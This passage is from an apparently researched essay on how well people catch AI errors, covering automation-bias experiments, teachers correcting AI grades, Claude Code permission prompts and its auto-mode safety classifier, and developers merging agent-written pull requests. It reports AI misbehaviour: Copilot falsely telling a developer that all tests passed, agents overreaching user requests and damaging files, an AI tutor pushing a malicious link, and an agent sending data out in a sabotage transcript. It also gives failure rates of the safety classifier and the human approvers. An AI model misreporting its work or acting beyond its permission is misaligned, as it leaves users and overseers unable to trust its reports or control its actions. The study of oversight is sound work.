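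An earlier study by some of the same researchers, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, did not find this fall. The researchers also recruited people through Prolific and took questions with known answers from existing benchmarks. They let participants search the web and asked them to spend no more than ten minutes on each question. On 122 questions about which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was unsure, some participants saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. When the model was right, this raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

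These participants were hardly more discerning. They adopted one of the model's suggestions 77.0% of the time when its main answer was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. But people working alone had correctly answered fewer than one in five of the questions where the main answer was wrong, so following bad advice could not lower accuracy much. The model's second suggestion was also sometimes correct. In the newer study, people working alone correctly answered more than a third of such questions. This may explain why bad advice lowered accuracy more in that study, although the studies also used different models and questions.

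Xu and colleagues also split questions into subtasks, but their result on deception was far worse. The model combined the human and AI answers to the subtasks into a final verdict, and it got all 17 deception questions in the comparison wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the problem into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so even a perfectly vigilant person checking those ten answers could not have caught the fault.

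### Questioning the model and searching the web

In the first of two experiments, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each answer four two-choice questions with help from a chatbot, GPT-3.5. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, and all had known answers. Participants first answered alone, then questioned the model as they liked and answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly.

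People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. The other 62.5% can be treated as a false-accept rate. The overall score implies that participants went wrong on about 18% of the questions the model got right, which can be treated as a false-reject rate. Together, these rates give a sensitivity of about 0.6, much the same as that of the programmers who judged AI-written assertions.

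Even this result overstates the participants' skill. The researchers read the 72 conversations and found that the model had switched to the correct answer on its own in 20 of them. In four, the person seemed to have clicked the opposite of what they meant, and in six they had learned nothing useful. One participant already knew the answer, and another had looked it up against the rules. In the remaining 40, the person had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together an answer from several replies, or both. Skilled questioning therefore corrected about 21% of the errors.

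Before the conversation, the researchers showed half of the participants an argument from the model for each of the two answers. These people moved less towards the model's answer and did better when that answer was wrong. However, their overall accuracy was not reliably higher, and the probabilities they gave for their final answers were less accurate by the study's measure. The comparison on wrong answers was exploratory, so the benefit needs to be tested in a new study.

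In the second experiment, people grew more confident in GPT-4's answers, right or wrong, after researching them online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its work, but their confidence in wrong answers rose too, and the guidance gave them no overall advantage.

Some rise in confidence would have been reasonable, since the model was usually right and a search that finds no problem is mild evidence that the answer is correct. But a useful search should lower confidence in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues point to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who has just read a persuasive account of a legal rule may search for the terms in that account and treat whatever seems to match as support. The same could happen with a solicitor's account, so this need not be automation bias. Still, it suggests that a reviewer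 who reports looking up a claim may not have tested it. Finding out whether more time helps would require experiments that vary the time limit.

### An assistant that is consistently wrong

In these studies the AI was right often enough to deserve some trust. The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included some assistants that were not. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, that had objectively correct answers but that people tend to find hard. The students then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5 instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Each conversation could last up to five minutes, but the average was just over one. After each conversation,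 the student answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had been unsure about. Students switched to the advisor's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half of the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong and each error had been pointed out to them. The researchers estimate that students this uncertain would have switched about 40% of the time anyway, so four errors in a row weakened the advisor's influence but did not remove it.

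The students had noticed the errors. Those whose advisor had always been wrong rated how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were less sure why, and gave almost equal support to the ideas that it was mistaken and that someone had told it to mislead them. The students do not seem to have been able to tell whether a particular argument was false. Across the groups, the advisor persuaded 82% of students when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. The fifth conversation raised students' average confidence from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

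Even this partial learning disappeared when people received no feedback. The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but did not tell them the correct answers between conversations, and the third directly compared people with and without feedback. According to the paper's headline figures, people who received feedback followed an assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which the researchers interpret as no advantage for a good record. The 21% is far below the 61% in the first experiment, probably because the later experiments ended with questions people already felt confident about.

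Prompt, clear feedback is rare outside an experiment. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult an AI about things they do not know, and that the results of bad advice may arrive late, have several possible causes or never become clear. A reviewer in that position may approve an unreliable agent's work for a long time without any reason to change their opinion of the agent.

The results do not fit well with the idea that complacency builds up while a system performs well. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors, although in the first experiment it rose from 80% to 95% for the advisor that was always right. Five short conversations are also a poor test of habits that may take weeks to form. The researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to persuade people of false answers, and an ordinary coding or research agent would not have such instructions,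 so these rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

### From answer keys to professional work

The AI was wrong more often in these experiments than good agents are in routine use. The model was wrong on one question in four in the law and surgery experiment and on about one in three in the study with the robot plans. The advisor in the last set of experiments could be wrong every time. People tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so false-accept rates at work could well be higher. But professionals may have more to lose from a mistake than a participant whose bonus is a dollar or two, which could make them more careful. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

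Most participants were not experts either. Xu and colleagues warn that their results could be very different with specialists, particularly on graduate-level science questions, where people working alone did badly. The experiment with three- and ten-minute limits used experienced readers and programmers, but none had written the task, worked on the surrounding project or had to maintain the result. A lawyer checking a contract for a regular client knows what the client wants and what went wrong last time. That knowledge should help the lawyer catch some faults, though it may also lead the lawyer to skim familiar clauses.

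Answering a benchmark question also requires less than most reviews do. The participants had to settle on one answer to a short, self-contained problem. A person reviewing a pull request can run the program, ask for changes, approve only part of the work, or wait for a colleague who knows the code better. The work may be mostly right, with one serious fault or several minor ones. A false-accept rate for yes-or-no answers does not measure how often such a reviewer would ask for the right correction.

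Researchers can only use questions with an agreed answer, which excludes many of the judgements that firms most want a person to make, such as whether a financial model rests on sensible assumptions or whether a report answers the client's real question. Those judgements usually have no answer key. Shi and colleagues examined more than forty sets of questions and rejected some because their only source of truth was an AI grader that nobody had checked against human judgement. This was good practice, but it means the results come from the kinds of work that are easiest to score.

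Even the accepted answer keys contain mistakes. For one transcript, the assisted participants agreed with the AI that an agent's behaviour was suspicious and were marked wrong. When the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had been sending data where it should not. The label seemed to be based on whether the agent's sabotage had succeeded, rather than whether it had behaved suspiciously. In another set, the "correct" choice between two replies was the one preferred by the person in the original conversation, but the researchers had not shown participants the earlier messages on which that preference may have depended. If reviewers and the AI both notice something that is missing from the key, researchers will score their agreement as over-reliance.

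These error rates also don't show how much people trusted the answers because they came from a machine. The last experiment on unreliable assistants comes closest to a comparison, since people followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. But the human advisors were other participants who wrote their own arguments, and some argued badly even when they were right. People may therefore have followed the AI more often because of its arguments, not because it was an AI. The instructions in the first experiment didn't even identify the advisor as an AI.

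## Experiments that change only whether the work is labelled as AI's

People who follow an AI advisor more often than a human one may do so because the AI argues better. Label experiments rule out that explanation by giving all reviewers the same faulty work and randomly varying only its stated source.

It can be sensible to check a reliable source less closely, so these experiments test for automation bias most cleanly when reviewers have everything they need to see the error themselves. Knowing the source then adds no information about whether the work is right.

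### Teachers correcting a wrong score

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, came close to this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. They preregistered the study and recruited through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums. The survey typically took about seven minutes, and they gave €0.50 to charity for each one completed. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a score of 5 out of 10. The survey randomly credited that score to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. The teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

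The score was always wrong by three points, which anyone could work out by counting the correct answers. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was.

The researchers defined the grading fairness gap as the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the deserved one. For work that deserved an 8, a teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

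| | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harsh: given 5, deserved 8** | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| **Lenient: given 5, deserved 2** | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The paper's headline figure is a 22% larger gap for harsh AI scores, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the gap of 1.38 under the colleague label. The adjustment accounts for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, such as age and experience. Without it, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both differences are well under one mark on a ten-point scale.

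An average distance also doesn't show how many teachers deferred completely. A difference of 0.30 points could mean that one teacher in ten left the whole three-point error in place instead of correcting it fully, or that every teacher moved the mark by 0.30 points less.

The label explained little of the remaining error. The average gap was 46% of the original three-point error when teachers were told that a colleague had given the harsh score, compared with 53% when they were told that the AI had. The suggested score of 5 may have influenced teachers whoever had given it, or some may have disagreed that each answer was worth two points. No group marked the same exercise without a suggested score, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The label effect held when the researchers moved the deserved mark up or down by a point.

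For lenient scores, the difference ran slightly the other way and could easily be due to chance. Its interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, so this result is only weak evidence that the label made no difference. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores. Under both labels, teachers ended up further from the deserved mark with lenient scores than with harsh ones.

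The researchers' explanation is that teachers see a strict grader as more competent. After entering their mark, teachers rated the original grader on five qualities. In separate analyses, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect on harsh scores and perceived responsibility for about 47%, with considerable overlap. But teachers who had kept a low mark may have rated the grader well to justify keeping it. The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's finding that teachers on average rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even for harsh scores, though the difference was smaller there.

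The teachers' willingness to let AI grade was also low, averaging −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou said in an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). The effect of the label on harsh scores was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those confident with technology. It was between 0.44 and 0.53 points in each of these groups, but small and possibly zero for their counterparts. Some of these estimates overlap, so the differences between groups are tentative.

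### Labels on code

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports the experiment closest to reviewing an agent's work. In it, 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was sometimes incorrect. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited the revision to a human or an AI. More complex code led participants to accept incorrect revisions more often. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no good evidence that it mattered more when the code was complex. However, if each label had about 190 participants making one decision each, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

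*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) also found no effect in a larger experiment at Microsoft. 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. Each piece came with a message stating either that AI had assisted with the code or that the author had used no AI. The researchers also varied the author's job title between Level 1 Engineer, a junior grade, and Principal Engineer.

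On a standardised scale, engineers rated authors who had used AI 0.03 points less competent, with an interval from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher. Their ratings of the code and the number of comments they left did not detectably change either. Some engineers may have overlooked the statement about AI, which was a single sentence, and the researchers did not directly check whether they had noticed it. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author had not.

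These results concern the engineers' opinions of the code and its author. The engineers did not have to approve or reject anything, and Butler and colleagues did not report what share of the planted bugs the engineers found under each label. An engineer could give the same rating under both labels but miss more bugs under one.

The author's job title did affect ratings: engineers rated principal engineers 0.18 points more competent than junior ones and their code 0.15 points better, although the code was the same. The size of any AI effect may therefore depend on which human the researchers choose for comparison. Goulas et al. attributed the human scores to a colleague. If they had attributed the scores to a head of department, teachers might have deferred to the human more than to the AI.

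### When the AI label makes reviewers stricter

In other experiments, people gave work less credit when they thought a machine had produced it, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In one of these, reported in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, 79 master's students and 14 professionals chose the better of two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. Both patches had passed the relevant tests. The researchers then told participants that a human had written one patch and a language model the other, although language models had written both, and let them change their minds.

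Participants abandoned their choice in 32 of 186 cases (17.2%) when told that a language model had written it, and in 12 of 186 (6.5%) when told that a human had. Students accounted for the whole difference, switching in 19.0% of cases with the AI label and 6.3% with the human one. The professionals switched twice under each label, but they made only 56 decisions in all, too few to show that experience removes the aversion.

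This set-up probably encouraged switching. Participants learned the supposed source immediately before the researchers asked them to choose again, and they could get a supposedly human-written patch just by changing their choice. A maintainer with one AI-written pull request has no second patch to choose, and may have to write the change themselves if they refuse it. Both patches had passed the tests, so a switch was not necessarily a correction or a mistake, and the result doesn't show that suspicion of AI makes people better at catching faults.

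Butler and colleagues describe three earlier sets of experiments that also found a penalty for AI. In 2020, before modern language models were in use, Huang and colleagues found that software engineers rejected patches more often when the patches were labelled as a machine's work. In 2025, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI 9% less competent. In thirteen experiments published the same year, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted others less when they disclosed using AI, even if only for proofreading. People who trust someone less do not necessarily check that person's work more closely.

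In an experiment by Tang and colleagues (2024), described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants searched and verified more when told that short pieces of code came from a language model, and their mental workload rose. Such a label may improve review by making people look harder, even though it does not show where the fault is.

Source labels also affect how people judge arguments. In the *Label Over Logic?* (2026) experiment, people trusted comments containing faulty reasoning more when the label named a human author than when it named a human and an AI together. Most participants correctly identified the assigned source when asked, so inattention is less likely to be a problem here than in the Microsoft experiment. Participants who were more familiar with AI did not seem less influenced by the labels.

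Familiarity with AI may nonetheless affect the direction of that influence. In Gai and colleagues' study, reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves imposed the penalty, while those who had adopted it imposed almost none. The Microsoft engineers showed no penalty, and 97.8% of them used AI to write code. Among the Greek teachers, those confident with technology seemed to defer most to harsh AI scores. These comparisons are between different kinds of people, and the three studies measured different things, but together they suggest that aversion may fade as AI becomes an ordinary tool. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that developers still commonly say they trust AI-written changes less. The teachers' behaviour is a reason not to treat such statements as a measure of how carefully people check.

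### From a student's mark to an agent's work

The teachers were reviewing an AI's judgement of students' work. If a teacher let a harsh AI score stand, good work received a low mark. For the student's work, that is closer to a false reject than a false accept. Poor work received too much credit only in the lenient version, where the AI label made no detectable difference.

If this result carries over at all to reviewers who see both an agent's work and an automated grader's rejection of it, it suggests that they may side too readily with an overly strict grader and so accept less of the work that graders reject. The experiment provides no evidence that people accept an agent's faulty code because an agent wrote it.

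The teacher's task was to check the AI's score, so the score can also be treated as the work under review. Leaving a wrong score in place is then a false accept, and the extra leniency towards harsh AI scores fits the definition of automation bias. But a general lowering of standards for AI should have widened the gap for generous scores too. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that people are less likely to correct mistakes they believe an AI has made, which is broader than the result for harsh scores.

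Every score in the experiment was wrong, so there is no measure of how often teachers rejected correct scores to compare with the gap. Teachers who trusted AI scores more would have done worse here, but they might have done better with a system that was usually right, because they would have left its correct scores alone.

Correcting a mark is also much simpler than reviewing a financial model or a pull request. The teachers had the relevant facts in a list of five items and had to change one number. A reviewer of a larger piece of work must first find the fault, and an AI label could affect both how long they search for faults and what they do about any they find. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could either increase reliance on AI or prompt people to judge more independently. Each teacher also saw only one score, so none could have grown complacent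 after a long run of correct ones.

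## Experiments that plant a dangerous request among an AI agent's approval prompts

People who supervise a coding agent often have to judge its actions as well as its finished work. Before the agent runs a command on the user's computer, it shows the command to the user, who approves or refuses it. Wrongly approving a command can cause damage, such as the loss of a database, that no later review of the code will reveal or undo.

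Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can review its actions themselves or leave the review to a second model. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the program in Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead, which makes it an automated grader of single steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, says the classifier sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task.

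### One planted command per session

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its subscription plans in August 2026. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes an experiment with 1,053 testers it hired through a research vendor. The testers used the agent in a test environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's decision.

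The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
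| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People accepted 800 of the 937 planted commands that the automated grader rejected, or about 85%. This apparent false-accept rate needs no correction for the grader's mistakes, because every planted command was dangerous by design. Across all 1,053 planted commands, including those the grader missed, people accepted 910, or 86%.

The testers did not see the classifier's verdicts, and more of them might have refused if they had seen a warning. The experiment also does not isolate automation bias, because no group saw the same commands requested by a human colleague.

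Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands, 943 (89.6%) instead of 937. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were weakest where a second check would have been most useful. They might have done better if they had seen only the few commands that the classifier allowed with lower confidence, but Anthropic did not test this.

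### Catches early and late in a session

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, not the same people early and late. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the planted prompt's position. If the position depended on how far a tester had got, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who had clicked quickly from the beginning.

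Even if the decline is real, it accounts for few of the misses. If all the testers had blocked the command at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have blocked it instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at first, contrary to the attention account, though some may have already formed a habit of approving while working with similar tools.

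Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. Most of their rules were "ask", and of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. The two groups' tasks differed in more than the number of prompts, and 18 prompts are hardly enough to tire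 anyone.

A third group in the experiment relied on an automated reviewer, which blocked 14.5 percentage points more of the overreach than the people with rules did. The people who judged every action individually therefore did better than the automated reviewer by about 5 or 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In Anthropic's experiment, the gap was much larger (13.6% versus 89%) and favored the classifier. That advantage may depend on the commands, the people and the number of prompts.

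### Approval rates in ordinary use

In Anthropic's usage data, people approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. The company suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex. In March, it had reported an approval rate of 93%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness when most requests are safe. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, more than real users do. The comparison with plans is a little more informative, because it shows that the same kind of user will sometimes reject what the agent proposes. But a plan is written in prose, which is easier to read than a shell command. People can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a 39% rejection rate does not mean that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

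The users who still answer prompts are also a selected group. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. People who dislike reading prompts have probably stopped seeing many of them, so the 97% may come from users who are more patient than average.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approvals involve little checking. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review therefore seems to predict little about how carefully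 developers review prompts. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to report often approving actions without close review (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long the developers had used agents.

Some prompts contain too little information for even a careful reader to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompting. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files. A few reports fit both groups. Closer attention would help when users don't read a prompt, but uninformative prompts need to better describe what the command will do.

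### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

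These are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement does not give the share of all sessions that the pipeline flagged in each mode. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful. Manual approval would then be safer. The pipeline could well flag auto mode more often if it reacts to attempts that the classifier has already blocked.

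Equal flagging rates would not make the comparison conclusive, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier are equally good at preventing it. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but provides little additional evidence.

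### The cost of blocking safe commands

A fair comparison between the testers and the classifier also requires each one's false-reject rate, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't give. The omission matters most for the testers. If they refused 3% of safe prompts, the same share that Claude Code's users refuse of all prompts, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.8. If they refused 13.6% of safe prompts, *d′* was zero, which is no better than guessing.

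Anthropic had published both error rates for the classifier in March. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The error rates were much higher in an independent test the next month. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent tasks that left the permitted scope or the level of risk deliberately vague. Among the actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones, so on these tasks it was about as likely to block a safe action as an unsafe one.

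Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Still, "clearly dangerous" commands were probably among the easiest for it to detect. Ji and colleagues did not test people on the ambiguous tasks, and people might have done just as badly.

The false-reject rate also limits what we can infer from the 85% figure about ordinary use. If 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous, and the classifier catches 89% of these and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, it will reject 89 dangerous actions and about 400 safe ones. A person who approved everything it rejected would be right about 82% of the time. In ordinary use, approving 85% of rejected actions could therefore look like an 85% false-accept rate even if most of those approvals were sound.

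In a small experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the safe ones. Much of this error was unavoidable, because the prompt showed neither the limits the user had originally set nor the agent's earlier steps. A second group saw both, with the steps in chronological order, and approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests and 87.5% of the safe ones. Their sensitivity to the difference between unsafe and safe requests was about 1.6, compared with 1.3 for the first group, so the extra information seems to have helped them tell the two apart as well as making them stricter. It also raised the median decision time from 16 to 39 seconds.

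Even with all the facts on the screen, people approved about a third of the unsafe requests. A fourth version, which linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, reduced this to 24.2%, though the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave volunteers good reason to be suspicious, so these approval rates would probably be higher where unsafe requests are rare.

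### A public game with many more decisions

A browser game provides far more data, but of lower quality. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduces the game. Players have 60 seconds to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands, and they know that some are threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results from more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

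On average, players missed about a third of the threats. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that reached beyond the project, for instance to stored passwords. The command they missed most often had a familiar name. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the history above the prompt showed what was wrong with it. They also refused many safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while refusing no more than one in five safe commands.

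The game's design has weaknesses that its large sample doesn't fix. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players came to the game to look for them, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a session and had no warning. That difference alone could explain much of why players missed a third of threats and testers missed 86%, since people miss more when targets are rare. Players could also replay the game and learn the answers, and a few submitted impossible scores directly to the server. Some of the threats were debatable. For example, one command displayed a settings file that holds passwords on some developers' machines but nothing sensitive on others.

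Players missed more threats towards the end of a game. The author suggests fatigue as a possible cause, but notes that players may have rushed as the clock ran down. A one-minute game cannot separate these explanations, and it is a poor model of fatigue over a working day. The game's most useful result is the high rate at which players refused safe commands. Anthropic did not report this rate for its testers.

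### What the testers had at stake

The strongest reason to doubt that working developers would approve 86% of dangerous commands is that the testers were working in someone else's test environment. A person who thinks a command can only damage a disposable copy has little reason to refuse it, or even to read it. In terms of the inspection rule, the testers' personal loss from a missed fault was close to zero, so approving everything may have been a sensible way to get through the session. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably check more carefully.

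Other features of the experiment could have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew someone was evaluating them. The planted command also replaced the agent's real request, so it may have stood out more than a dangerous command that arises naturally from the task. These effects seem unlikely to outweigh the effect of having nothing at stake, but the experiment provides no way to measure them.

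It is also unclear how much the testers knew. The announcement calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), calls them "paid developers". Anthropic doesn't report their experience or whether they could recognise the commands as dangerous when asked directly. Without that check, we can't distinguish testers who never read the prompt from those who read it but didn't understand it, and longer reading time would help only the first group.

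Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It was defending a change to its product, and it promotes auto mode as a way to leave its agents running for hours. It did not publish the planted commands, so outsiders cannot check how closely they resemble the actions the classifier is instructed to block. A close resemblance could have inflated the 89%, though it would not explain why so few people refused. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and in March it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. Willison finds it believable that the classifier does better than constant manual approval, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

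An employer could repeat the experiment with people who are accountable for the outcome. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes showing human approvers materially incorrect requests during their work and blocking those actions before they take effect. It also proposes recording how long approvals take and how often people reject or edit a request. If approval has become a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy gives it. Because the planted requests would be mixed with ordinary ones, the firm could also check a sample of rejected requests to estimate how much safe work its reviewers reject.

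## Records of how developers review code written by AI agents

Developers who merge an agent's code into their own project have to live with the result, unlike Anthropic's testers, who had nothing of their own at risk. They often merge such code in public on GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together. Each pull request (a proposed change to the code) shows who submitted it, what reviewers wrote about it and whether anyone merged it. Many projects also use continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the software and runs tests and other checks each time someone adds a commit (a saved set of edits) to the pull request. GitHub displays the results beside the change. For many changes, researchers can therefore compare an automated grader's result with a person's decision without setting up an experiment.

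CI results are visible to the person deciding whether to merge a change, unlike the hidden tests that benchmarks use. Someone who merges a change with a failing check has usually had the chance to see the failure, and either overlooked it or decided that it didn't matter.

### Merges with failing or missing checks

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, counted how often developers merge agent-written changes that have not passed every check. They collected pull requests by four agents (Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex) up to August 2025, from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. They scored each developer by the share of the project's closed pull requests that developer had written or reviewed, and classed those above the 80th percentile as core and the rest as peripheral. Their analysis of checks included only changes merged by the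 developer who had given the agent the task. Peripheral developers merged 5,319 of these and core developers merged 1,018.

| | All checks passed | Checks failed | No checks run | Not accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peripheral developers** | 43.1% | 20.0% | 19.1% | 17.8% |
| **Core developers** | 51.2% | 16.5% | 11.2% | 21.1% |

Peripheral developers therefore merged about 1,060 changes with failed checks, and core developers about 170. Together, the two groups merged roughly 1,130 more changes on which no checks had run. For those changes, the developers had no grader's verdict to override, and some of the projects may not have had any checks.

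The published percentages do not add up to 100%, and the last column shows the remainder. The paper counts a change as passing only if every check ends in "success", and as failing otherwise. If the remaining changes had checks that ended in some other way, they should also count as failures. The failure rates would then be nearly identical, at 37.8% for peripheral developers and 37.6% for core developers. The paper's conclusion that core developers more consistently insist on passing checks therefore depends partly on how the missing changes are classified. The difference in how often the two groups merged without any checks does not depend on this classification.

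In one of the paper's examples, a developer on a Microsoft project asked Copilot to migrate a set of user-interface tests. When the checks failed, the developer told Copilot, which replied that it had resolved the issue and that all tests were passing. The checks failed again. After several more attempts the tests passed, and the developer merged the change with two integration checks still failing. The developer had relied on the automated grader rather than Copilot's claims, and had twice sent the work back because of it. The developer may well have considered the two remaining failures and decided they were harmless, though the paper doesn't report whether they were.

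### Innocent reasons to merge anyway

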